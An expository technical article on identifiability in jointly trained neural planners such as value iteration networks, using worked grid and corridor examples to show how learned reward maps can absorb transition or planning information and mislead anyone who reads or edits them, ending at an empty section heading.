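# Why the reward, value and transition parts of a jointly trained planner may not compute what their names say

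## Planners that are trained as a single network

A planner is a program that chooses actions by predicting their consequences. To do this, it needs a model of which situation follows which action and how good each situation is. Engineers used to write these two things down by hand or estimate each from measurements. Since about 2016, researchers have also built neural networks that contain a planner and trained the whole network at once, adjusting every part until the final output is right. The parts keep their textbook names, such as "reward", "value" and "transition", but they may not do the jobs those names describe, because this kind of training scores only the final output.

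### Markov decision processes and value iteration

The usual setting is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that state s′ comes next, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain all the information needed to predict the next state and reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this assumption fails when the state is badly designed or the agent can only partly observe it.

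A policy is a rule that says which action to take in which state. The value of a state is the total discounted reward to expect from there onwards: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Under the best possible policy the values satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

In words, the value of a state is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. The unknown V appears on both sides, so value iteration solves the equation by repetition. It starts with any guess for V, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. As Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values for any discount below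 1.

Suppose a courier robot can move between two rooms. Picking up the parcel in room A gives a reward of 2, and picking up the parcel in room B gives a reward of 10. Either pickup ends the job. Moving between the rooms always succeeds and gives no reward. The discount is 0.9, and all values start at zero.

| | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In A, pick up | 2 | 2 |
| In A, move to B | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
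| In B, pick up | 10 | 10 |
| In B, move to A | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| **Value of A** | 2 | 9 |
| **Value of B** | 10 | 10 |

After one step of the calculation, the robot in room A would take the small parcel, because the large one does not yet affect the values for that room. After two steps, moving to B is worth 9, so the robot would move instead. A third step raises the value of going back from B to A to 8.1 but leaves the values of both rooms unchanged, so the calculation has converged.

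The discount matters as much as the rewards. With γ below 0.2, the robot would take the small parcel instead. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example of a short one-dimensional track with a reward of 1 at one end. With γ = 0, only the last move before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, every move is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't help the agent choose between moves. With γ = 0.9, the agent prefers the shortest path.

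### From an algorithm to a stack of layers

Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, observed that image-recognition networks already perform the operations needed for one round of value iteration on a grid map. A move on a grid leads only to nearby cells, so the sum in the Bellman equation is a weighted sum over a small patch of the map. If moves work the same way everywhere, the weights are the same at every cell, and a convolutional layer can compute the sum. The layer has one output channel per action, and taking the maximum across the channels gives the new map of values. Repeating both steps K times with the same weights performs K rounds of value iteration.

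An encoder before this stack turns the raw input, such as an overhead picture, into a reward map with a number for each cell. Layers after the stack convert the action values at the robot's current position into a probability for each action. Each weight in the convolution stands for the discount multiplied by a transition probability, so the network does not represent them separately.

Everything in the chain is differentiable, so one can calculate how much the output would change if any number inside changed slightly. End-to-end training uses this to reduce a loss, which measures how far the output is from what it should have been. The loss might measure, for example, how improbable the network made the action that an expert chose, or how far its predicted value was from the return the agent then received. The gradient of the loss gives its sensitivity to every adjustable number in the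 network, and training moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

In the courier example, training can correct the output by changing the wrong number. Suppose that moving between rooms really has a reward of −1, so the true value of moving from A is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, but the network still computes 9. It does so from the reward for moving (0), the reward for the parcel in B (10) and the discounted transition weight (0.9). With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients for these numbers are 1, 0.9 and 10 respectively. One training step of size 0.01 therefore changes them to −0.01, 9.991 and 0.8, and the new output is 7.98. The reward for moving, the only number that was wrong, has barely changed. Nearly all of the correction went into the transition weight, which was right, because that weight is multiplied by a large number. Once the output reaches 8, the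 gradient is zero, so further training on this layout will not change how the correction was divided among the three numbers.

In a full network, the encoder outputs the reward numbers, so the same gradient also reaches the encoder's weights. The gradient passes through the maximum only along the action with the highest value, so that example does not correct the rewards on the other branches.

This also works for planners that are not a fixed stack of layers. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (2018) applies it to a controller for continuous motion. The controller uses a model of the dynamics, the continuous counterpart of the transition model, to search for the sequence of controls with the lowest total cost (a reward with its sign reversed). Differentiating through every iteration of that search takes time and memory that grow with the number of iterations, so the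 paper instead differentiates the conditions that hold at the solution, which takes roughly as much computation as one more pass of the solver. The solver has to converge first, or the gradients will usually be wrong. A loss on the controller's actions can then train the cost and the dynamics together, as in the grid case.

### Learning the model first, and planning afterwards

*Reinforcement Learning* describes an older approach in which the agent first learns the decision process, including its transition probabilities and rewards, and then computes a policy from what it has learned. In practice the two stages often alternate, so that the agent can use an unfinished policy to choose which data to collect next. Each part has its own training target. The transition model is trained to predict the states that the agent went on to observe, and the reward model is trained to predict the rewards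 that the agent received. These parts are grounded, in that each is trained to predict the thing it is named after. Their predictions can still be inaccurate, but anyone can check them against new data.

There were good reasons to stop training the model separately from the planner. Tamar and colleagues point to robotics, where an accurate model is hard to obtain and a planner that relies on an inaccurate one can perform very badly. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2017) argues more generally that earlier work trained the model almost independently of the planner that would use it, so the model was poorly matched to the agent's goal. Some of those models could predict nearly pixel-perfect video, but agents built on them still had not overtaken the best model-free agents. The predictron instead updates its encoder, model and value function jointly to predict value accurately.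 A later survey, *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020), gives this approach its own category, distinguishing methods that learn transitions for a conventional planner from those that learn "both the transition model and planning steps end-to-end".

Training a planner as a single network gives no guarantee that its parts represent what they are named for. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards and transitions their planner uses need not be those of the task, as long as the resulting plan is useful. The same is true of the encoder's output. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) notes that a map learned through a planner need not match the labels a human annotator would give it.

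### What the output leaves open

If we know only that two whole numbers multiply to 12, we can't tell whether they are 3 and 4, 2 and 6, or 1 and 12. Statisticians would say that the product is identifiable and the factors are not. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) defines a parameter as identifiable if any two settings of the model that produce the same output must agree on that parameter. It is non-identifiable if changes elsewhere in the model can fully compensate for a change in it. Two settings of a planner's components are equivalent if they give the same output on every input under consideration. The courier's 9, for example, could come from a discount of 0.9 and a parcel worth 10, or from a discount of 0.75 and a parcel worth 12.

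Biological models can have the same problem. *Observability and Structural Identifiability of Nonlinear Biological Systems* (Villaverde, 2018) describes a model of blood sugar in which one parameter governs how fast the body secretes insulin and another governs how strongly insulin acts. If an experimenter can measure glucose and the mass of insulin-producing cells, but not insulin itself, then doubling the first parameter and halving the second leaves both measured curves unchanged. The data determine only the product of the two parameters, so researchers can't use the model to infer how much insulin is in the blood, however well it fits.

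More measurements of the same kind do not help here, and Villaverde calls the attempt "doomed to fail". Measuring something else, such as insulin, or knowing one of the two parameters from another source does help. Wieland and colleagues distinguish this structural problem from a practical one, in which more data or less noisy data would determine the parameter. The distinction also applies to planners, where longer training on the same sort of example may fix a practical problem but cannot fix a structural one.

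Some of this freedom is harmless. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a method for training encoders without labels and proves that, under certain statistical assumptions, the encoder recovers the true state of the world up to a rotation of the coordinates. This rotation doesn't affect planning if the encoder, transition model and cost function all use the same rotated coordinates. The theorems cover only the encoder; it remains to be proved that the transition model is also identifiable. The freedom causes trouble in cases like the courier's training step, where part of what belonged in the reward ended up in the transitions.

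### Reading a goal off the reward part, and changing it there

This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn what a system is pursuing by inspecting its reward part, or to change what it pursues by editing only that part. Someone who only wants good actions from a planner can ignore it, because equivalent settings, by definition, act equally well on the inputs considered.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long promoted systems that use a learned model of the world to plan towards an explicit objective. LeCun (2024) asks for these systems to be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". LeCun (2026) presents a version in which the system searches for actions that serve a task objective, while separate guardrail objectives implement the safety constraints. This design is attractive because, if the objective is a separate component, people can inspect the system's goal by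 inspecting that component.

Whether each module does the job it is named for depends on the training. LeCun's 2022 proposal keeps the basic cost fixed instead of training it, which removes one source of drift. But the essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* raises the concern that other modules could learn policies of their own, especially under end-to-end training, which would undermine both the system's interpretability and the safety measures built on it. One commenter on the essay contrasted this with separate training, which offers at least some hope that the part labelled "world model" does what a person would call world modelling. Another was moderately optimistic that a world model can stay just a world model, since designers can tailor its structure narrowly to that job. That may be right, but it is a claim about particular architectures and needs to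 be checked in each one.

John Wentworth's essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes changing a trained system's goal by finding its internal search process, finding its internal representation of the goal one would like it to have, and pointing the search at that representation. In a network with a built-in planner, the first step is already done because the designers put the search there. The proposal still assumes that the goal enters the search at only one place. Critics in the comments doubted this because efficient search relies on shortcuts, which are often specific to a goal. A chess engine's rules of thumb about which moves tend to win, for example, are of little use for keeping as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal, as straight-line distance does in a maze, and so would still work if the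 goal changed. For a jointly trained planner, one can test this disagreement by measuring how much of the goal is encoded outside the reward part.

The way to test whether a component computes what its name says is to change it by hand and check whether the robot then behaves as the name predicts. For example, suppose one courier network holds the numbers in the table, while a second has a reward of 9 for moving out of room A and a transition model on which that move ends the job. Both compute 2 for picking up the parcel in A and 9 for moving, and 10 and 8.1 for the same actions in B, so their outputs can't distinguish them. Cutting the reward for the parcel in B from 10 to 1 makes the first robot, starting in A, pick up the small parcel there, as it should. The second network still computes 9 for moving out of A, so its robot goes to B. There the network computes 8.1 for going back and only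 1 for the parcel, so the robot returns to A and keeps moving between the rooms without ever picking anything up. Reading the second network's reward part would also be misleading, because it would suggest that the robot's goal is to leave room A.

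## A five-cell corridor: the same behaviour from different rewards

The courier network with the misleading reward part also had a false transition model. A reward part can mislead just as badly when every transition is right, because rewards can trade off against the discount. A five-cell corridor is enough to show this exactly.

### The corridor and its values

Cells A to E lie in a row. The robot can move left or right, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. Entering E or staying there pays 1, and every other move pays nothing. The reward depends only on the cell where the robot ends up, so the reward map has one entry per cell, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) from A to E. The discount γ is 0.5. If s′ is the cell that a move leads to, the value of the move is

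Q(s, a) = R(s′) + γV(s′)

and V(s) is the larger of the two Q-values in cell s. A robot in E does best by staying there, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. A robot in D collects 1 on entering E and then has a discounted 0.5 × 2 still to come, which also makes 2. Each cell further left is worth half as much as the one before it, so the true values are V* = (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 2).

The right-hand side of the formula contains only s′, so moving into a given cell is worth the same from either side. Moving into A is worth 0.125, B 0.25, C 0.5, D 1 and E 2. These numbers rise from left to right, so the robot always moves right.

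### Moving the plan into the reward map

Now give the planner a smaller discount g, and replace its reward map with

R_g = R + (γ − g)V*

This planner has the same Q-values as the original. If we substitute V* into its Bellman equation, a move into s′ is worth R(s′) + (γ − g)V*(s′) + gV*(s′). The terms in g cancel, leaving the original Q-value, R(s′) + γV*(s′). The larger of the two original Q-values in each cell is V*(s), so V* solves the new planner's Bellman equation. A Bellman equation with a discount below 1 has only one solution, so the new planner computes V* and therefore the original Q-values.

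| Discount g | Reward map (A, B, C, D, E) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.025, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 |

Any loss computed from the Q-values, or from action probabilities based on them, is the same for all four rows. In the last row, the planner picks the larger of the entries for the two cells within reach, without looking ahead. The encoder has already done the planning, and the map labelled "reward" holds the long-term worth of each move. The algebra also works for discounts between 0.5 and 1, where some of the map's entries become negative.

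In *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) deliberately use the same exchange to speed up learning over long horizons. They lower the discount from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and add (1 − λ)γh(s′) to the reward, where h(s′) is a guess at the long-term value of the next state. Setting h = V* and λγ = g gives the corridor formula. They prove that h = V* introduces no bias for any λ, so with λ = 0 an agent that has the true values can act on immediate rewards alone.

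The guess at V* need not be perfect. One of their examples is a chain of ten cells in which the best policy under a discount of 0.9 always moves right. Halving the discount alone produces a short-sighted policy. Also adding the values of a randomly moving agent to the reward lets the agent recover the best achievable return from its starting cell, because those values rise and fall along the chain much as V* does. An encoder could therefore do much of the planning with only a rough estimate of V*.

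### Changing the goal by hand

Suppose an engineer wants the robot to go to A instead of E. The obvious way is to set the entry for E to 0 and the entry for A to 1, and leave the rest of the network unchanged. With g = 0.5, the new map is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), a mirror image of the old one, and the robot walks to A from every cell.

The other planners still have nonzero entries for B, C and D. After the edit, all four planners move left from A, B, D and E, so the outcome depends on what they do in C.

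| Discount g | Map after the edit | In C, left is worth | In C, right is worth | Robot starting in C, D or E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | walks to A |
| 0.4 | 1, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0 | 0.717 | 0.355 | walks to A |
| 0.25 | 1, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 0.458 | 0.6 | shuttles between C and D |
| 0 | 1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 | shuttles between C and D |

When g = 0, the planner only compares neighbouring entries. In C, the entry on the left is 0.25 and the entry on the right is 1, so the robot moves to D. In D, the entry on the left is 0.5 and the entry on the right is 0, so the robot moves back to C.

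For g = 0.25, suppose the robot shuttles between C and D. Then V(C) = 0.5 + 0.25V(D) and V(D) = 0.25 + 0.25V(C), which gives V(C) = 0.6 and V(D) = 0.4. From C, the robot could instead head for A. Staying in A for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.25) = 1.333, and a robot in B can also get 1.333 by moving to A, so moving from C to B is worth 0.125 + 0.25 × 1.333 = 0.458. That is less than 0.6, so the robot shuttles.

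For g = 0.4, staying in A is worth 1/0.6 = 1.667, and moving from C to B is worth 0.05 + 0.4 × 1.667 = 0.717. Moving to D and then turning back is worth only 0.355, so the edit works again. It starts working at a discount of about 0.29. Above that, the planner's own lookahead gives the new reward in A enough weight to outweigh what remains of the old plan.

The intermediate entries cause the failure. In the intended map they are zero because B, C and D give no reward. In the other maps they encode a plan for reaching E, which the edit leaves in place. Subtracting 1 from the entry for E and adding 1 to the entry for A, instead of overwriting them, doesn't help either. With g = 0, this gives (1.125, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 1), and a robot starting in C still heads for the right-hand end.

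So the edit can work on a planner whose reward map is wrong, as it does at g = 0.4. A successful intervention shows that the reward part controls behaviour well enough to produce that change, but its entries may still not be the true rewards.

### Why the loss does not favour the intended rewards

To move along this family of settings, one raises the discount slightly and lowers each entry of the reward map by that increase times the cell's value. This leaves the output and the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component in that direction. The same holds before training has finished, because for any reward map and discount, one can compute the resulting values V and use them in place of V* to construct a family of planners with the same output.

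*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives the general rule that if a change to the parameters leaves the loss unchanged from every starting point, gradient training moves at right angles to that change. Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, and each step is still at right angles to the change at the point where the step begins.

When training moves the parameters at right angles to a symmetry direction, some combination of them often stays fixed throughout. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) collects known examples of these conserved quantities. The link between symmetries and conserved quantities holds only under certain conditions, and *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) works these out for several kinds of network. Where a conserved quantity exists, it keeps its initial value during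 training, so the initial weights affect which equivalent setting the network reaches.

### How one error is divided between reward and discount

The effect is easiest to calculate for a single move. Entering E is worth r + g·v, where r is the map's entry for E, g is the discount and v is the value of E. The target is 2. If we fix v at its true value of 2 and train only r and g, with half the squared error as the loss, every pair with r + 2g = 2 fits perfectly. This includes the intended r = 1, g = 0.5 and all the pairs in the table of corridor maps.

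The error is e = r + 2g − 2, and the gradient is e for the reward r and 2e for the discount g, so g moves twice as far as r. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, therefore follows a straight line along which 2r − g stays constant.

If training starts at r = 0 and g = 0, the reward has to rise by some amount t and the discount by 2t, so t + 4t = 2 and training ends at r = 0.4 and g = 0.8. If it starts at r = 1 and g = 0, the equation is 1 + 5t = 2, and training ends at r = 1.2 and g = 0.4. The reward was correct at the start of this second run, and training made it wrong. Only starting points with 2r − g = 1.5, such as r = 0.75 and g = 0, lead to the intended pair.

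*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) describes the rule these end points follow. In a linear problem with more unknowns than equations, if gradient flow reaches a perfect fit, it is the one closest to the starting point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the same equation at half the scale. Starting from zero, gradient flow on x₁ + 2x₂ = 1 ends at (1/5, 2/5), which doubles to the 0.4 and 0.8 above.

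Which solution is closest depends on how the network stores its numbers. Zhao also considers a version in which the trainable numbers are the square roots of x₁ and x₂. In this version, x₁ and x₂ grow slowly near zero, and the one with the larger effect on the output grows faster. From a very small positive start, training ends near (0, 1/2), so in the corridor the discount would account for the entire correction.

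The optimiser matters too. Tamar and colleagues trained value iteration networks with RMSProp, which divides each number's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. This division cancels the factor of two between r and g, so from zero both would rise together to 2/3.

| Start | Training | Final reward r | Final discount g |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0, g = 0 | gradient flow | 0.4 | 0.8 |
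| r = 1, g = 0 | gradient flow | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| r = 0, g = 0 | RMSProp | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| both just above 0 | gradient flow on square roots | near 0 | near 1 |

All four results fit the target equally well. In a full planner, v depends on r and g, so it would also change during training and the path would no longer be straight. The final division would still depend on the starting point and the optimiser.

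### Rescaling the rewards

The discount is not the only place to which part of the reward's job can move. The simplest alternative is a change of units. If the encoder multiplies every reward by a positive number α, every value and Q-value is also multiplied by α. In a network that turns Q-values into probabilities by

P(a | s) ∝ exp(w·Q(s, a))

the output layer can undo this by changing its weight from w to w/α. The number α has to be positive because a negative one would turn the largest Q-value into the smallest, and the planner's maximum would then select the wrong branch.

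Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with the same states. They compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents, and regard this ambiguity as superficial. That seems right for someone who only reads the map. The corridor exchange is more serious because its planners stop agreeing when someone edits the rewards.

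The scale of the reward map still matters to someone who edits it. Suppose the intended network has w = 1, and an equivalent network has w = 0.1 and the map (0, 0, 0, 0, 10). After an edit that puts 1 in A and 0 in E, the intended network moves left from C with a probability of 68%, but the rescaled one with a probability of only 52%. The rescaled network prefers left only slightly because a reward of 1 in its map counts for a tenth as much as it does in the intended network.

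### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping changes the rewards while leaving the discount and the output layer alone. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a sequence of moves, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, after discounting, so only −Φ(s) for the starting state remains. Hence Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the best action stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the corresponding proof for agents that choose actions at random with probabilities proportional to exp(Q). For these agents, the common factor exp(−Φ(s)) cancels, so even the probabilities stay the same.

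Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the result in 1999 and made it standard in reinforcement learning. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse: shaping is the only additive change to the rewards that is guaranteed to preserve the best policies whatever the transitions are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that other changes can also preserve them for one fixed set of transitions.

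Setting Φ = V* in the corridor makes the value of every cell zero. The reward for each move right becomes 0, including the move into E, which previously had a reward of 1. The rewards for moving left become negative: −0.125 for staying in A, −0.375 from B, −0.75 from C, −1.5 from D and −1 from E. Someone inspecting this reward part would find penalties for moving left but no goal.

The edit fails differently here. Setting the reward for entering E to 0 changes nothing, because it is already 0 for the moves that matter. If the engineer also sets the reward for entering A to 1, a robot starting in A, B or C goes to A, but a robot starting in D goes to E and stays there. Moving left from D still carries a penalty of 1.5, which is larger than the value of the distant reward in A.

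Shaping with V* subtracts the value of the cell the robot leaves, so it needs a reward for each move. The corridor exchange leaves out that subtraction, which is why one number per cell is enough and the Q-values stay the same. Cheng and colleagues show that the two sets of rewards differ only by a further shaping term, calculated with the lower discount.

### Recoding a hidden state

Many planners work on a hidden state instead of a map. The encoder turns the input into a list of numbers h, the transition model predicts the next list, and the reward and value parts read their answers from it. If φ is any invertible function, the network can use φ(h) in place of h throughout:

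- the encoder outputs φ(h);
- the transition model f becomes φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹, which decodes the state, applies the old transition and encodes the result;
- the reward part r becomes r ∘ φ⁻¹, and the value part changes in the same way.

For linear systems, φ is an invertible matrix P. If the state evolves as h′ = Ah + Ba, where a is the input, and the output is Ch, then replacing A, B and C with PAP⁻¹, PB and CP⁻¹ leaves the relation between inputs and outputs unchanged (*An Interventional Perspective on Identifiability in Gaussian LTI Systems*, 2023). *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) describes the same freedom in its model's shared hidden coordinates, and adds that limiting how far the dynamics can stretch the state would still leave rotations undetermined. *Echo State Networks as State-Space Models* (2025) concludes that, without further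 structure, a tidy form such as a diagonal transition matrix is the modeller's choice rather than a discovery about the system.

Recoding is less of a problem than the other exchanges, because the reward part still outputs the same reward in the same situation. It becomes a problem when someone changes one coordinate of the hidden state or moves a part to another network. Suppose h has two coordinates and the reward equals the first. An equivalent network could store their sum in the first coordinate, leave the second unchanged, and have its reward part subtract the second from the first. Adding 1 to the second coordinate would lower the reward by 1 in this network but have no effect on it in the original. Swapping the two networks' reward parts would make both predict wrong rewards.

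### Where the exchange breaks down

In a single corridor, the encoder can store the five numbers it needs. On a new map with a different goal, it has to calculate V* from the picture, and the architecture may not allow that. Tamar and colleagues observe that information about a goal L steps away needs at least L rounds of value iteration to reach the robot. An encoder is limited in the same way because each small convolution carries information only a short distance. The grid-world encoder in their paper has two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters, so each entry of its reward map depends only on cells within two steps.

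In a corridor of 21 cells, with the robot in the middle and the goal at one end or the other, an encoder that sees two cells in each direction gives the robot's two neighbouring cells the same entry whichever end the goal is at. With g = 0, the planner has no basis for choosing between them. So if the encoder is shallow, training on many maps with distant goals forces the planner to do some of the looking ahead.

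A deeper encoder could do that work instead of the planner. Tamar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary convolutional network of depth K could in principle perform the same computation as K rounds of their planner. Such a network would be harder to train. When they gave each round its own weights instead of sharing weights across rounds, success on 16 × 16 maps fell from 98.2% to 91.9% with a fifth of the training data, and from 99.3% to 95.6% with all of it.

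Even with a shallow encoder, the robot's behaviour does not fully determine the reward, because shaping works with any potential, including one that depends only on a cell's immediate surroundings. The discount may also be undetermined if the loss depends only on which action is best, because with the intended map (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) the robot walks right at every discount between 0 and 1.

The Q-values are equal only if value iteration has converged. If the values start at zero, the Q-values after K rounds are within 2g^K of their final values. After ten rounds, that bound is about 0.002 for g = 0.5 and far smaller for g = 0.25. But after one round, the planner with g = 0 is already exact, while the intended planner still gives zero for both moves from A, B and C. The reward in E doesn't affect the Q-values in A until the fourth round. A network with too few rounds can therefore fit better by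 moving the planning into its encoder, in which case the wrong rewards give a lower loss than the intended ones.

The corridor shows what the loss permits, but not how often trained networks end up with a map like the one for g = 0, because training can reach some settings more easily than others even when their outputs are the same. For example, Cheng and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm for simulated robot control learned much worse when they added potential-based shaping to the rewards, although such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. They attribute this partly to the change in the scale of the rewards and values, to which such algorithms are very sensitive.

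## Value iteration networks: what the reward map holds

The reward map of a value iteration network has one number per cell, so it can be plotted as an image. Tamar and colleagues did this in 2016 and found that the map looks much as its name suggests. However, it also contains information that belongs in the transitions, and the results of later work on mazes are less clear.

### From a picture to a move

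Tamar and colleagues first tested the network on square grids with randomly placed obstacles. A robot can step in eight directions and has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The input is a pair of images the size of the grid. One has a 1 at every obstacle, the other has a 1 at the goal, and both are 0 elsewhere. The encoder applies 150 small filters to these images and combines the results with one more filter to produce the reward map.

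In each round of value iteration, a convolution with ten channels computes ten Q-values for each cell from the rewards and current values of that cell and its eight neighbours. The largest Q-value becomes the cell's new value. The number of rounds, K, is 10 for 8 × 8 grids, 20 for 16 × 16 and 36 for 28 × 28. A final layer turns the ten Q-values at the robot's own cell into a probability for each of the eight moves.

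Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018), in *Gated Path Planning Networks*, write one round in a form equivalent to

Q(a, s) = Σ_δ [ W_R(a, δ) · R(s + δ) + W_V(a, δ) · V(s + δ) ]

V(s) = max over a of Q(a, s)

where δ runs over the nine cells of the patch. In ordinary value iteration, both sets of weights would come from the same transition probabilities, and W_V would equal W_R times the discount. Here the convolution treats rewards and values as two channels of one image and learns separate weights for each. The weights don't have to be probabilities or sum to one, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*.

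For each grid size, the network was trained to imitate shortest paths that an exact planning algorithm had computed on 5,000 random maps, seven paths per map. These data contain no rewards, so training never compared the reward map with a measured reward.

### Success on obstacle maps and on Mars

Tamar and colleagues compared the network with two others that have no built-in planner: an ordinary convolutional network and a fully convolutional network, the kind used to label every pixel of an image. The table gives the share of new maps on which each network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle.

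| Grid size | Value iteration network | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

On the largest grids, the fully convolutional network predicted single steps slightly better than the value iteration network (a loss of 0.09 against 0.11) but reached the goal much less often. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the planning structure confines the value iteration network's errors to less important parts of the path. This result is good evidence that the network plans, but a success rate doesn't show which part of the network holds which piece of the plan.

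Another test used overhead photographs of Mars. Each photograph covers a 16 × 16 grid, and a cell is an obstacle if the ground there slopes by 10 degrees or more. The network receives the photograph and the goal but not the slopes, so its encoder must learn to recognise steep ground from example paths alone. The network succeeded 84.8% of the time. For comparison, Tamar and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the true obstacle labels and planned shortest paths on the map it produced. This method succeeded 90.3% of the time.

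The small gap suggests that the encoder finds most of the steep ground that matters for choosing a route. The evidence is indirect because both figures are success rates. Comparing the reward map with the slope data cell by cell would test this directly.

### What the plotted maps show

Tamar and colleagues plotted the reward map that the network trained on obstacle grids produced for a sample layout. The map is very positive at the goal, very negative at obstacles, and a slightly negative constant everywhere else. The values computed from it peak at the goal and rise towards it around the obstacles. Tamar and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a useful planning computation. Lee and colleagues plotted the reward map of a network trained on mazes and saw a similar pattern, with a large reward at the goal and large negative rewards on the walls.

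The most informative feature of the first map is that the open cells all have the same number. If the encoder had done the planning, as in the corridor with g = 0, these numbers would rise towards the goal. They don't, so the rounds of value iteration must have done the long-range planning. The encoder could hardly have done it, since it sees only two cells in each direction.

In two other experiments by Tamar and colleagues, long-term worth did enter the reward part, because the design or the training procedure put it there. One was a hierarchical network for large grids. Its first planner computes values on a half-resolution copy of the input. The network enlarges these values to full size and gives them to a second planner as an extra reward channel, so part of the second planner's "reward" is a rough plan for the whole map. On 28 × 28 grids, success rose from 97% to 98.1%, while the number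 of rounds of value iteration fell from 36 to 16.

In the other experiment, the network followed links through Wikipedia to find a page that matches a short text. The planner worked on a smaller version of the site. To save time, Tamar and colleagues first trained the rewards with K = 0, which means no value iteration, then froze them and trained the rest of the network with K = 4. Without lookahead, a page's reward is useful only if it reflects how promising the page is for the whole search, as in the corridor with g = 0. The network also output the discount, using a function that ranges from −1 to 1, so the discount could be negative.

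### Walls stored as rewards

The convolution uses the same weights for a step to the right beside a wall as in open ground, so no choice of weights can represent the wall blocking that step. Wang and colleagues note that the general 2016 design allowed the transitions to depend on the picture, but that the implementation did not. The reward map is the only part of the planner's model that differs from cell to cell, so a wall can appear only there, as a penalty for entering its cell.

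Tamar and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and write that the network still plans successfully "by appropriately shaping the reward". They use "shaping" loosely, because potential-based shaping leaves the best actions unchanged, while these penalties are meant to change them. Lee and colleagues call the penalties a workaround.

A penalty can replace a wall only if it is large enough. Suppose the robot moves in four directions on a grid with the corridor's rewards and discount of 0.5, so entering the goal is worth 2. One wall cell stands between the robot and the goal. Going around it takes four moves and is worth 0.5³ × 2 = 0.25. If the wall has a reward of −1, going through it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the robot goes around.

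If an engineer doubles the reward at the goal, going around the wall is worth 0.5 and going through it is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the robot now drives into the wall. In a planner whose transitions include the wall, doubling the goal's reward would double every value and leave the route unchanged. So even when a reward map has the goal and walls in the right places, editing it can make the planner choose the wrong route.

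Whether the penalty belongs in the reward map depends on the task. Tamar and colleagues also trained the network by trial and error, giving the robot 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. A negative number at a hole is a correct reward in that task, but in a maze where a wall only stops the robot, a negative number at the wall represents a fact about transitions.

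In the corridor, the intended rewards were among the settings that fitted equally well, so training could have reached them from the right starting point. A value iteration network in a maze has no such setting, because its architecture can't represent the true transitions. The walls would stay in the reward map even with a different starting point or a better optimiser. An architecture in which transitions differ from cell to cell could move them out, but more than one setting would still fit equally well.

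### What the separate weights leave open

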